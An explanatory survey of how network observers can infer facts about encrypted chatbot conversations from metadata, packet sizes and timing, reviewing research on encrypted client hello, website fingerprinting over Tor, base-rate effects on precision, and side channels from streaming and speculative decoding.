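# What Network Observers Can Learn About Private AI Conversations

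## What an observer on the network can see

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run in data centres, so every question and answer crosses the internet. Encryption protects the text, so the owner of a café's Wi-Fi cannot read a customer's question about a lump or a banned political party. The owner can still tell that the customer is using a chatbot, and can see the conversation's metadata, which consists of the network addresses at both ends, often the name of the website, and the size, direction and time of every packet (a small parcel of data).

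A network observer is anyone who can record encrypted traffic between a user and a service without decrypting or altering it. Traffic analysis is drawing conclusions about a communication from its metadata alone. The practice is older than chatbots, but the way chatbots send their answers gives observers unusually detailed data. An AI provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs a chatbot or sells access to a model, while an internet provider connects the user to the internet and usually has nothing to do with the chatbot.

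### One question, there and back

Suppose someone using a café's Wi-Fi asks ChatGPT about the signs of depression. Whoever runs the router can record the packets, and if the network is open, so can anyone within radio range. They can watch only while the customer is there, and they may not know the customer's name.

At work, the employer owns the router and may own the phone or laptop too. A company can install its own root certificate on staff devices, which makes them trust the company's equipment as if it were the website. The company can then decrypt each connection, read it and encrypt it again. Ristić, in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?* (2026), lists this among the ways firms keep control of their traffic. An employer that does this reads the question itself, so it has no need to study packet sizes and is no longer a network observer in the sense above. Otherwise, the employer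 is in roughly the same position as an internet provider.

The internet provider carries the packets next. It sees no more detail than the café did, but it carries the household's traffic month after month and has the customer's name and billing address.

A state that taps a cable, or has an internet provider's cooperation, can record the traffic of a great many people at once. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) examines states that might store encrypted traffic today in the hope of breaking the encryption later. It estimates that keeping a selected 1 percent of global traffic would cost on the order of a billion dollars, which the largest states could easily afford, whereas keeping everything would take vast infrastructure. The state therefore has to choose what to keep as the traffic arrives, and it has to choose mainly by metadata, such as the server's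 address and the site's name, so this metadata affects whose encrypted conversations are stored.

A virtual private network (VPN) sends all of a user's traffic through another company's servers inside a second layer of encryption. The VPN operator can then see what the internet provider would otherwise have seen. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) lists VPN providers as possible observers, along with local internet providers and company firewalls.

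The AI provider has to decrypt the question to answer it. Often a hosting network such as Cloudflare, which receives connections on behalf of millions of websites, decrypts the traffic first. Both companies have the text, and neither is a network observer. The answer then travels back past everyone who could record the question.

The observers along the path see much the same metadata, but they differ in how many people they can watch, how long they can watch them, and whether they can identify the person behind the traffic.

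### What encryption covers

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. It begins with a handshake, in which the phone and the server agree on a secret key and the server proves its identity with a certificate. After that, TLS encrypts everything the two exchange. Jeong and colleagues explain that a passive observer therefore cannot see full web addresses, the contents of pages, or the text of prompts. The observer can still see site names, the order in which a device contacts them, and the timing and length of the packets.

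Length survives because of how the ciphers work. Older block ciphers round each message up to a multiple of a fixed size, such as 16 bytes, and so blur it a little. The stream ciphers common in TLS today don't, as McDonald and Bar Or explain in *Whisper Leak* (2025), a study by two Microsoft researchers. They write the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the ciphertext is the encrypted message, the plaintext is the original and C is a small constant. A message 40 bytes longer than another is still 40 bytes longer after encryption. McDonald and Bar Or are careful to say that this is no flaw in the cryptography of TLS. It is a side channel, meaning an unintended source of information, and it exists wherever the length of a message depends on something private.

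The question itself leaks a little in this way. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues sent 60 prompts from six categories (summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanation and adversarial requests) to ten openly available models. The median encrypted question took up under 80 bytes in one category and almost 1,400 in another. A program given only the outgoing traffic picked the right category 52 percent of the time, against 17 percent for guessing, but it had mostly learned how long the questions were. Pouryousef and colleagues treat length as a shortcut, since a user can lengthen a question without changing its subject, and they tested the answers separately.

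### The name of the service

Two steps at the start of a connection normally reveal which website a person is visiting. First, the phone asks the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, for the numerical address of a name such as chatgpt.com. In its original form, a DNS lookup is unencrypted. The phone then starts a TLS handshake with the server. Because one server may host many websites, the phone's opening message, the ClientHello, includes the name of the one it wants in a field called the Server Name Indication, which anyone on the path can also read. The newest web protocol, HTTP/3, encrypts its first packet, but anyone on the path can derive the keys from values they can obtain, so the name remains exposed, as *Site names in QUIC connections and a report of forged-packet blocking* (2026) explains.

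Encrypted DNS hides the phone's lookups from observers along the route. The phone sends them through an encrypted connection to a DNS company, which can still see the domain names. On its own this achieves little, because the same name appears unencrypted a moment later in the TLS handshake.

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the site name during the handshake. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, the March 2026 internet standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, describes the mechanism. In outline, the website's host publishes an encryption key in the DNS. The browser fetches the key and uses it to encrypt an inner opening message that contains the real site name. The outer opening message contains a harmless name shared by all the host's sites, which for Cloudflare is cloudflare-ech.com. The server decrypts the inner message and continues the handshake with it. If the server can't decrypt it,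 the browser may try again with a fresh key.

When a site hosted by Cloudflare uses Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), an observer learns from the handshake only that the user has contacted something at Cloudflare. The protection depends on how many sites share the same addresses, so a service with its own addresses gains almost nothing. Rescorla and colleagues warn that ECH is not enough by itself, since unencrypted lookups or a distinctive server address can still reveal the site. The host also still knows which site the user visited. Cloudflare's *Encrypted Client Hello* (2023) promised that only the user, the site's owner and Cloudflare would be able to tell.

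As of late 2026, most browsers support Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), but most websites do not. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues) reports support in Firefox, Chrome, Edge, Brave and Opera, while Safari ships with the feature off. Phone operating systems also matter, because many people use chatbots through apps, which often rely on the operating system's networking. Google brought ECH to Android 17 in August 2026, according to *Google deploys support for Encrypted Client Hello on Android 17* (Moon, 2026). For Apple devices, a developer's request, *Enable Encrypted Client Hello (ECH, RFC 9849) by default on iOS/iPadOS*, describes an option that individual apps can use but reports finding no system-wide setting.

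Hajda and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains and found 1.1 million with ECH in February 2025, 99.99 percent of them run by Cloudflare. Firefox's usage data from 2025 show about 180 million real ECH handshakes a day, against more than 60 billion in which the browser sent only a dummy ECH field, which it does when it has no key. In April 2026, Ristić still named Cloudflare as the only host with support. He noted that OpenSSL, the software most servers use for TLS, had just added ECH, and he expected the new version to take years to spread. Vercel, another hosting company, has begun a limited rollout in the United States.

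There is little evidence on whether chatbots use ECH, but what exists suggests that ChatGPT does not. The test site defo.ie, which belongs to a project that builds ECH into OpenSSL, keeps a dated log of the addresses its visitors check. The log shows that chatgpt.com published no ECH key on 13 November 2026. Without a key, a browser cannot encrypt the site's name, so an observer could read "chatgpt.com" in the handshake. The IP addresses in the same entry belong to Cloudflare, which supports ECH, so the missing key seems to be a matter of settings. According to Cloudflare's documentation, ECH is on by default for free customers, and customers on other plans can switch it on or off. The log also shows no key for google.com on 14 November, but Gemini has its own address, and the log has no entries for Gemini, Claude or Microsoft's Copilot from 12 to 14 November. An older scan, *RFC 9460 Adoption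 Analysis* (2025), found no ECH key at any of the 100 most popular websites in September 2025.

Even a site that adopts ECH can leak its name. Hajda and colleagues used a browser with ECH and encrypted DNS to load about 150,000 sites that advertised ECH. The first connection kept the name hidden in 97 percent of cases, but nearly 9 percent of the sites exposed it later in the same page load, typically because a related address, such as one beginning with "www" or "api", lacked the protection. Chatbot pages may also fetch material from several addresses, so an ECH key for the front page alone would not guarantee that the name stays hidden.

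Some states block ECH, and some network operators would rather keep the website's name visible. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) discusses the consequences of ECH for operators who rely on seeing the name. Cloudflare's documentation advises companies that must filter traffic to do so at their own DNS server. An employer who runs that server sees the lookups whether or not the website uses ECH.

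### Why the answer shows in the packets

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the question and all the tokens before it, so the model must produce the answer in order. A long answer takes many seconds, so most chatbots stream it, sending each piece as soon as it is generated. The text then appears gradually, and the user doesn't have to wait for the whole answer before reading.

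If a server streams each token in its own TLS message, the encrypted message is as long as the token plus a constant, so an observer can learn the length of each token in order without reading the text. An ordinary web page doesn't reveal these lengths because the server already has the whole text and can send it in large blocks. Many services send several tokens together, which is known as batching. Batching hides the individual token lengths, but an observer can still see the size of each batch and the time between batches.

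Packet timing also reveals information. Pouryousef and colleagues found that the typical gap between arriving packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds depending on the model. Some services use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so predictable passages come out faster than surprising ones. McDonald and Bar Or describe work by Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr showing that someone on the network can measure these changes in speed. McDonald and Bar Or also describe a study in which the number of tokens in a translation depended on the target language, so the time a translation took was a clue to the language.

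Answers can hint at the subject of a conversation because different kinds of question produce answers of different shapes. A proof goes step by step, for example, while a summary is a paragraph or two. Using only the traffic from the answers, Pouryousef and colleagues' program picked the right category for 67 percent of prompts it had not seen before, more than it had using the questions. Its most common mistake was to confuse code with mathematics, where the answers tend to have a similar multi-step structure. This suggests that the program recognised the form of an answer, which is only a rough guide to its subject.

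### Use, topic and words

The mildest leak from an encrypted chat is that an observer learns a person uses a chatbot at all. The observer can read this directly if the site's name is visible, and the pattern of the traffic may still help if it is hidden. Pouryousef and colleagues' program told ten models apart with 97.7 percent accuracy without being given any addresses.

How much a site's name reveals about a visitor depends on the site. In October 2026 the US senator Ron Wyden asked federal agencies to hide their site names from anyone monitoring traffic (Keith, 2026, *Sen. Wyden*). Some 350 federal addresses, including an FBI tip line and a crisis site for veterans, expose who visits them (Amir, 2026, *FBI tip line and veterans crisis site among 350 federal web addresses*). A crisis line's name reveals the subject of the visit, but a chatbot's name is the same whether the user asks about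 recipes, homework or suicidal thoughts. A person who takes a sensitive question to a chatbot instead of a specialised website therefore reveals less to their internet provider, as long as the provider can see only the name.

An observer has to infer the topic of a conversation, usually by fingerprinting. This means recognising a page, topic or program because its traffic resembles recorded examples. The result is always a probability, so an observer who is sure that a phone contacted chatgpt.com can at best conclude that the conversation was probably about depression.

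The exact words are the hardest thing for an observer to recover. A series of token lengths greatly narrows down the possible sentences, but many still fit, so the observer gets plausible text that may not be the real text. The text an observer can try to recover is also mostly the chatbot's, because the answer arrives in hundreds of small pieces. In the tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, every question fitted into a single packet, which reveals little beyond its length and timing.

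### How to judge a detector

Many experiments on encrypted traffic take place in a closed world, where every recording belongs to one of a known list of classes and the program only has to pick the right one. Pouryousef and colleagues say that theirs is such a test. Their program was given only conversations from six categories, and they assumed that the observer could tell exactly where each exchange began and ended. An open-world test, like a real network, also includes kinds of traffic the program was not trained on, so the program must be able to label a recording as matching none of the known classes. Closed-world accuracy can show that a signal exists, but not how often someone who acted on it would be wrong.

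Recall is the share of conversations on the watched topic that a detector catches. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic. A detector that flags every conversation has perfect recall but useless precision. Precision depends on the detector's quality and, separately, on the base rate, which is the share of all conversations that are on the watched topic.

Say there are N off-topic conversations for each on-topic one, and the detector wrongly flags a fraction f of the off-topic ones. For every on-topic conversation the observer then gets, on average, a number of correct flags equal to the recall and f × N false ones. Hence

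precision = recall / (recall + f × N)

Suppose a detector catches every conversation on a topic and wrongly flags just 1 in 100 off-topic ones. If there are 10,000 off-topic conversations for every on-topic one, the detector flags 100 off-topic conversations for each correct one. Its precision is 1/101, or about 1 percent, even though many people would call it 99 percent accurate.

McDonald and Bar Or assume a ratio of 10,000 to 1 to represent a rare topic in a large volume of traffic, but the right figure will vary enormously with the topic. If one conversation in a hundred or so concerned health, about half of those the same detector flagged would actually be about health. Common subjects are easier to detect reliably than rare ones, so a patient asking about health has less protection than a dissident discussing a rare topic.

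An observer can trade recall for precision by flagging only the clearest cases, and McDonald and Bar Or expect surveillance to work this way, since false leads waste resources. Even then, if off-topic conversations outnumber on-topic ones 10,000 to 1, a detector that catches a tenth of the on-topic conversations must wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100,000 off-topic ones for half its flags to be correct. Confirming a rate that low takes a very large test. If a detector raises no false alarms in 10,000 off-topic conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, with the same ratio and recall, about 97 percent of its flags would be wrong.

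## Fingerprinting encrypted web traffic: laboratory tests and real traffic

Researchers have tried to recognise web pages from encrypted traffic since around the turn of the century, and they ran into the problems of rare targets and false alarms long before chatbots existed. People who now study chatbot traffic borrow their methods. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024), for instance, compares its basic test, in which a program decides which of two prompts a user sent, to closed-world website fingerprinting. Web researchers also long disputed whether laboratory results carry over to real networks, and the same objections apply to chatbot studies.

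A web page consists of files such as text, images, scripts and fonts. A browser fetches them in much the same way on every visit, and the amounts of data differ from page to page. A network observer can therefore load a page repeatedly, record the encrypted traffic, and train a program to distinguish it from the traffic of other pages. The observer must be able to load the same pages as the target, and anyone can load public pages.

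### Pages about health, law and money

Miller, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic*, studied an observer who can already see the name of the website and wants to know which page someone is reading. They were concerned with cases where the page is far more sensitive than the site. Many people visit a hospital's website, but the page may show whether a visitor is preparing for an appendectomy or an abortion, or takes medicine for diabetes or for HIV.

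The researchers chose ten large American websites. Three were about health (Mayo Clinic, Planned Parenthood and the healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente), three were about finance and two were about legal help. The other two were Netflix and YouTube. In December 2013 and January 2014, automated browsers loaded a sample of roughly 500 to 1,000 pages from each site, for a total of 463,125 page loads. The program identified the right page 89 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the best earlier method and well under 1 percent for guessing.

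Much of that accuracy came from following a reader through several pages. Given a single page load, the program was right 72 percent of the time. It did better when it also used the site's links, because readers mostly move between pages by clicking. Two pages in a row were enough for most of the improvement, and about 15 were enough for all of it. Someone who arrives from a search engine and leaves after one page is therefore harder to follow than someone who browses the site for half an hour.

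Miller and colleagues tested under more realistic conditions than most earlier studies, which had stopped browsers from keeping copies of files and recorded everything on one machine. Stored copies make later page loads smaller, and websites send different material to visitors with different cookies (small files that identify a returning browser). Under the more realistic conditions, the accuracy of the worst-affected of four programs fell from 68 to 50 percent. The 89 percent figure also comes from these conditions.

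This is still a closed-world result, which Miller and colleagues argue is fair because an observer who knows the site can collect recordings of all its pages. That seems right in principle, but their first pass over the Mayo Clinic site found about 33,000 distinct pages, and the test used only a small sample of them. They also didn't test phones, differences between browsers and operating systems, or people with several tabs open. Two of the three health sites were among the three sites where the program did worst, partly, the researchers suspect, because the same page sometimes counted as two. The study is good evidence that encryption gave readers of these sites much less privacy than they probably assumed, but weaker evidence for any particular success rate, especially on the web of 2026.

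### Tor in the laboratory

Most of the later work concerns Tor, a network that hides which websites its users visit. Tor passes traffic through three relays, mostly run by volunteers, called the entry, the middle and the exit. Layers of encryption ensure that no single relay knows both who the user is and where the traffic is going. Tor also cuts data into cells of about 512 bytes, which removes packet length as a clue. An internet provider watching a Tor user sees a connection to the entry relay but not the destination, so the secret in this setting is which site the user is visiting.

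The first attempt to fingerprint Tor traffic, by Herrmann and colleagues, relied on packet lengths and identified 3 percent of visits in a closed world of 775 pages. Panchenko and colleagues raised that to 55 percent on the same data in 2011, and other teams soon passed 90 percent on smaller sets. Sirinam and Juarez (2018) recount this history in *Deep Fingerprinting* and report the result that became the standard for comparison. They recorded 1,000 visits to each of 95 sites and trained a type of neural network developed for image recognition, which identified the right site 98.3 percent of the time. Older programs scored between 92 and 97 percent on the same recordings. The new program also recognised over 90 percent of visits protected by a padding scheme that Tor's developers were considering at the time.

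Sirinam and Juarez then ran an open-world test, adding visits to 20,000 sites that the program had never seen and that were not on its watched list. The program reached a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.94, but almost one visit in three was to a watched site (9,500 watched visits and 20,000 others). At one setting, it caught 95.7 percent of watched visits and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the rest. With 1,000 other visits for every watched one, those rates would give a precision of about 12 percent.

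Sirinam and Juarez also acknowledged that nearly all studies of "website" fingerprinting up to then, including their own, had simplified the problem by testing only home pages.

### What the laboratory left out

Tor's developers had raised the problem of false alarms years earlier, in the Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks*, a blog post from 2013. Suppose an observer wants a list of everyone who reads a certain page about a protest, and the program wrongly flags a fraction f of other page loads. The chance that an innocent user gets flagged at least once in n page loads is

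1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a false positive rate of 0.2 percent, which the post describes as typical of published results, 18 percent of innocent users would be flagged at least once after 100 page loads each, and 86.5 percent after 1,000.

This calculation assumes that errors on different page loads are independent. The same post argues, more convincingly, that errors recur on particular pages. If a harmless page resembles the watched one, the program will flag it on every visit. In that case the list of suspects would probably be shorter than the formula predicts, but regular readers of the look-alike page would appear on it repeatedly, and watching them for longer would never clear them.

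Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, examined the assumptions made in laboratory tests. They recorded visits over Tor to the home pages of the 100 most popular websites, and changed one condition at a time between the recordings used to train the program and those used to test it. The table gives the results for one of the stronger programs of the time.

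| What differed between training and test | Accuracy with matching conditions | Accuracy with the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A second page loading in the background | 77% | 8–10% |
| Tor Browser 3.5 against 3.5.2.1 | 76% | 72% |
| Tor Browser 2.4.7 against 3.5.2.1 | 63% | 12% |
| A connection in Singapore against one in New York | 76% | 69% |
| A connection in Leuven against one in New York | 67% | 9% |

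Opening a second tab reduced the program's accuracy the most, even though Juarez and colleagues counted it as right if it named either page. The network results are less clear-cut. The Singapore and New York machines sat in data centres owned by one company, while the Leuven machine was on a university network. The researchers think this explains why the Singapore and New York pair matched so much better than the other.

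Accuracy also fell as the recordings aged. A program trained on one day's recordings was right less than half the time within ten days, because websites change constantly. For example, Juarez and colleagues report that recordings of Google's German home page in mid-February fell into two groups by size, because the page carried a Valentine's Day drawing for part of that period. An observer can make fresh recordings, but if the watched list is long enough, they may go stale faster than the observer can replace them.

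When tested on the real browsing logs of three people, a program trained on popular home pages recognised 15 percent of the visits it could have recognised for one person, 16 percent for another and 1 percent for the third. In the larger set of logs that these came from, more than half of the addresses were not home pages.

Finally, they calculated how the share of correct flags depends on the base rate, which is the share of all visits that go to the watched pages. The observer in this test watched for the home pages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter among some 35,000 pages. The program caught 80 percent of visits to those four and wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of visits to the others. If people visited every page equally often, only about 0.4 percent of its flags would be correct. People visit those four far more often than that, and with visit frequencies from the real logs, the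 figure rose to 53 percent. For four less popular pages, most flags would be wrong. The paper gives the correct share as 0.13 percent, but its own rates work out to about 13 percent, so the printed figure looks like a slip.

Juarez and colleagues acknowledge that an observer in the right position can avoid some of these difficulties. Someone targeting one person may be able to find out which browser and connection that person uses and make recordings with the same setup. An internet provider monitoring all its customers with one program cannot match every customer's setup. This matters for dissidents, whose situation may be closer to that of the individual target.

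### Tests on genuine traffic

Up to this point, nobody had tested fingerprinting on the traffic of real Tor users, because an observer near the user cannot see which site a visit goes to and so cannot check whether the program identified the site correctly. For *Online Website Fingerprinting* (2022), Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso ran an exit relay, whose operator can see which site each visit goes to but not who the visitor is. This let them collect real visits along with the correct site for each. To protect users, they replaced site names with pseudonyms and did not store the recordings.

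In one week of July 2020, their relay handled 3.9 million recordings covering 671,149 websites. The program was right more than 95 percent of the time for a watched list of five popular sites, less than 80 percent for 25 sites, and less than 60 percent for 100 sites. The researchers explain that a longer, more varied list is more likely to include a site that some unwatched page resembles.

Cherubin and colleagues also drew up a second list from sites of all levels of popularity, 307 of which appeared in the week's traffic. Average accuracy was again around 60 percent, but for 262 of the 307 sites, the program missed more than three-quarters of the visits. One site with over 15,000 visits, which the program recognised almost perfectly, had pulled the average up. The researchers suspect those visits came from the Tor Browser checking for updates, not from people choosing to read the site.

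A separate week-long test in April 2021 compared a program trained on automated visits, as in nearly all earlier studies, with one trained on genuine visits. The researchers used average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that summarises precision over all levels of recall. On genuine traffic, the program trained on automated visits scored 0.03 and the one trained on genuine visits scored 0.52. The 0.52 was the best result among ten watched lists of five sites each, and some of the other lists scored as low as 0.02. Some sites are much easier to recognise than others, so a study that reports only one watched list may get an unusually high or low score because of the sites it chose.

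In one respect, these tests may have underestimated what a real observer could do. Such an observer sits near the user, at the opposite end of Tor from the exit, and traffic changes a little as it crosses the network. When Cherubin and colleagues trained on traffic recorded at the exit and tested on traffic recorded at the entry, using their own automated visits, accuracy for 50 sites fell from 76 to 65 percent. An observer who trained on recordings made near the user would avoid this loss.

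Because Cherubin and colleagues stored so little, nobody could repeat their experiment. For *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) therefore built GTT23, a dataset that other researchers can request. Over 13 weeks in 2023, eight exit relays recorded a random sample of 13.9 million circuits (the paths that Tor sets up for its users' connections) to 1.14 million different domains. The researchers scrambled the domain names irreversibly.

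Real Tor traffic looked little like laboratory traffic. About 80 percent of the domains appeared only once. Half of the circuits carried no more than about 10 kilobytes, whereas more than 90 percent of web pages are over 450 kilobytes, so most circuits probably never carried a complete page. Jansen and colleagues also reviewed 28 earlier datasets. All of them contained only web traffic, mostly automated visits to popular pages, and did not reflect how often people visit each site. In the two datasets they compared most closely, a typical site accounted for 4 to 10 of every 1,000 visits. In GTT23, a typical site accounted for 1 in 2,000, even among sites with enough visits to compare.

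The same three researchers used this kind of data in *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor* (2024). They adjusted recordings made at the exit to look more like what an observer near the user would see, and concluded that such an observer would probably do much worse than laboratory datasets suggest. How much worse depends partly on the program the observer uses, as Deng and colleagues (2025), who also tested on GTT23, got better results with a different neural network.

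### The reply from the entry relay

In the strongest recent reply, *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) argue that Cherubin and colleagues made the observer weaker than necessary. An exit relay sees only the domain, so a program trained on traffic recorded there has to treat every page on a site as the same, even though the pages can produce quite different traffic. A sensible observer would load the pages of interest, label each one correctly, and record the traffic at the entry, where the real surveillance would take place.

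The researchers ran an entry relay and used their own machines in Canada, Australia and Britain to visit 103 watched pages through it. For the background, they used the traffic of real Tor users who happened to connect through the relay, without trying to find out where it went. They collected more than 800,000 recordings. The best program, the 2018 design Deep Fingerprinting, reached a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922 when trained on traffic from machines on one network and tested on traffic from another.

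This result is serious because the background traffic was real and the program's accuracy did not collapse when the network changed, as it had for the programs of 2014. Shadbeh and colleagues also report that the best programs held up as recordings aged. An entry relay can tell a user's circuits apart, and so separate pages that load at the same time, while an internet provider cannot. The researchers report that fingerprinting still worked in tests without this advantage.

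The result leaves two doubts. First, the watched visits were all automated page loads, so the recall figure measures how well the program finds the researchers' own visits. Real visits may be messier. Cherubin and colleagues tested on real visits to watched sites, but at the exit. Second, the researchers who used automated visits discarded about 99 percent of the real circuits before testing, mostly because those circuits were too small to be one of the watched pages. They argue that an observer could do the same, which seems fair.

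The second doubt is about the base rate. Watched pages made up 9 percent of visits, or one for every ten other visits. Together, the precision and recall imply that the program wrongly flagged about 0.4 percent of other visits. At that rate, precision would be about 68 percent with 100 other visits for each watched one, 18 percent with 1,000, and 2 percent with 10,000. Shadbeh and colleagues chose pages from sites outside the 10,000 most popular, and they estimate that a random visit would reach one of them at most once in 10,000 times. An observer could improve precision by flagging only the clearest cases, or by watching people already under suspicion, who would visit the watched pages more often.

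The papers on the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Fingerprinting on Tor seems to work for an observer who has a short list of pages, recent recordings of their traffic, and a reason to suspect particular people. Nobody has shown that it can identify every page that everyone visits, and the studies of genuine traffic suggest that it cannot.

### From pages to answers

A chatbot user on an ordinary connection is in some ways easier to watch than a Tor user. The service's name is usually visible, and encrypted messages keep their exact lengths instead of arriving in uniform cells. Mixed traffic should also be less of a problem, because the observer can use the server's address to separate a conversation from most of the device's other traffic. This is harder if the user has a VPN or runs two conversations at once. In these respects, Miller and colleagues' work on health pages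 is a better guide to chatbots than research on Tor.

Chatbot conversations vary more than web pages do. A page is fairly fixed, so an observer who loads it gets nearly the same traffic as the target did. A chatbot writes each answer afresh, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce answers of different wording and length. People also ask about the same thing in many different ways. Wording alone affects the traffic, and Pouryousef and colleagues found that rewriting the prompts made it harder, though still possible, to tell which model was answering. There is no single recording of "a conversation about depression" to match against, so a program has to learn what many such conversations have in common.

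Closed-world tests are harder to defend for chatbots than for websites. Miller and colleagues could argue that an observer who knows which site someone is visiting can record every page on it. An observer who knows which chatbot someone is using cannot record every answer it might give, so a closed-world score leaves out most of what people actually ask. A chatbot study's results can also look better than they should if the same prompts appear in both training and testing, because the program may learn those prompts instead of the topic. The same overlap is fair in a web test, where the aim is to recognise particular pages.

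The length of the watched list also means something different for chatbot conversations. Many tests check whether a conversation is about one chosen topic, which resembles the short lists on which web fingerprinting did best. But one topic can cover more variety than 100 home pages, and detecting one topic is little evidence that an observer could sort all of a person's conversations by subject. As with websites, some topics will probably be much easier to recognise than others, so an average over topics should be treated as cautiously as an average over sites.

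Recordings of chatbot traffic should also become outdated, in this case when the AI provider replaces the model or changes how it sends answers. Pouryousef and colleagues' program could tell models apart, so a new model would probably make old recordings less useful. The ten-day figure from 2014 reflects how often popular home pages changed, so it doesn't apply to chatbots, which might stay the same for months and then change suddenly.

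Randomness in a chatbot's answers could also help the observer in one way. On the web, a harmless page that resembles a watched one sets off the same false alarm on every visit, so further watching adds no evidence. If a chatbot's false alarms come partly from chance variation between answers, they should be spread across more people, and several flagged conversations from one person would be better evidence than one. How much better depends on how random the errors are. Someone who often asks about a neighbouring subject, such as a nurse who looks up drug doses, could still set off the detector repeatedly.

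## Experiments on recognising the topic of a conversation

An observer can recognise a topic only if answers on that topic share something that encryption doesn't hide, such as how fast they arrive, how long they are, or how the server divides them into packets. Since 2024 several groups have looked for such patterns. They sent the questions themselves and recorded their own traffic, so they knew the topic of each conversation, but they didn't test real users' conversations.

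### Why predictable text arrives faster

With speculative decoding, the drafting method described earlier, the gain in speed depends on how many of the small model's guesses are right. A large model normally does one round of computation for each token, and every round takes about the same time, but in one round it can also check a whole draft of perhaps five tokens. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it disagrees with, and puts its own choice in that place. A round in which the large model keeps j drafted tokens therefore yields j + 1 tokens. If a round takes time T, and the small model's own time is negligible, then

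time per token ≈ T / (j + 1)

With a draft of five tokens, the chatbot can answer up to six times faster when every guess is right than when every guess is wrong. The small model guesses well when the text is predictable, such as a count from 1 to 100, and badly when it is a list of random numbers. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) puts the overall speedup at two to five times, which gives companies a strong reason to use the method.

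Carlini and Nasr found signs of something similar in OpenAI's models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took as long to answer easy requests as hard ones, while the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered the easy ones twice as fast. They couldn't tell which technique OpenAI had adopted, but an observer doesn't need to know this as long as the speed depends on the text.

To test whether response timing reveals a conversation's topic, researchers ran open models on their own server with five different speed-up methods. They simulated users who wanted either medical advice about some symptoms or help with a piece of code, and used ChatGPT to write the users' replies. After ten messages, a program given only the timing told the two kinds of conversation apart 89.5 to 99.8 percent of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The program was less accurate when it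 had the timing of only one answer.

This is a strong result on a fairly easy problem. Half the conversations were about medicine and half about programming, and the text of the two is very different. Carlini and Nasr themselves point out that real users could talk about anything.

Their most accurate results on commercial models came from their basic two-prompt test, which is even narrower. The program had to tell a request for the first 50 numbers in order from a request for 50 random numbers. For GPT-3.5 it was right 94.7 percent of the time. For Claude 3 Opus it was right only 60 percent of the time at first, because Anthropic's servers sometimes sent several tokens together, but its accuracy rose to 100 percent once the researchers accounted for this. An observer will rarely know that someone sent one of two particular messages, so these figures mainly show that the timing signal exists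 in commercial services.

In the test closest to ordinary use, Carlini and Nasr sent 40 questions to the ChatGPT website, each about either medicine or programming. They had to use packet sizes as well as timing. From a single answer, their program named the right subject 79 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 82 percent for GPT-4o. They don't say whether the program had already seen the test questions, which could matter with only 40 of them. In a separate test with stories in ten languages, the program picked the right language about half the time, against 10 percent for guessing. German, Russian and Chinese were the easiest to recognise.

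They also trained such a program once and tested it over the following month to see how long it stayed useful. For two Claude models it worked equally well throughout. For GPT-4 Turbo it slowly got worse, and for GPT-3.5 it worked for about a month and then dropped to the level of guessing, apparently because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

### Recognising a question from a list

Speculative decoding also affects packet sizes. When the server sends all the tokens from one round together, a successful guess produces a larger packet. Wei and colleagues studied this for the case of a medical chatbot that answers a limited set of questions about diseases, all of which an observer could ask beforehand.

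They sent 50 medical questions to an open model on a server more than 1,500 miles away. Their program identified the question from packet sizes 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. When they imitated Carlini and Nasr's approach on the same server, using only timing, they got 14.4 percent. Network delays change the timing of packets but not their sizes, which probably explains most of the gap. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) report that speed-ups such as speculative decoding make both the timing and the size of packets depend on the private text.

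The 77.6 percent figure was measured at a temperature of 0.3, a low value for the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. At 1.0, the figure fell to 24 percent because the same question produced more varied answers.

Rewording the questions did more damage. In tests of three other forms of speculative decoding, the program's success at low temperature was above 90 percent when users asked exactly the questions on the observer's list. When ChatGPT rephrased the questions, the best results were between 19 and 40 percent. Wei and colleagues then trained the program on questions about the symptoms of 50 common diseases and tested it on the original set of medical questions. It named a disease with similar symptoms 23 to 36 percent of the time, against 6 percent for a random choice from the list. (GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judged which diseases were similar.)

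That is still a leak, but for most purposes an observer who is wrong about two patients in three has learned little about any one of them. The high figures apply to a service with a fixed menu of questions, such as a clinic's automated assistant, and not to a general chatbot, whose users choose their own words.

### The length of the answer

Even when a service doesn't stream its answers, an observer can estimate their length. The model produces an answer token by token, so the time a user waits is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, asked what an observer who already knows the service's purpose can learn from this number.

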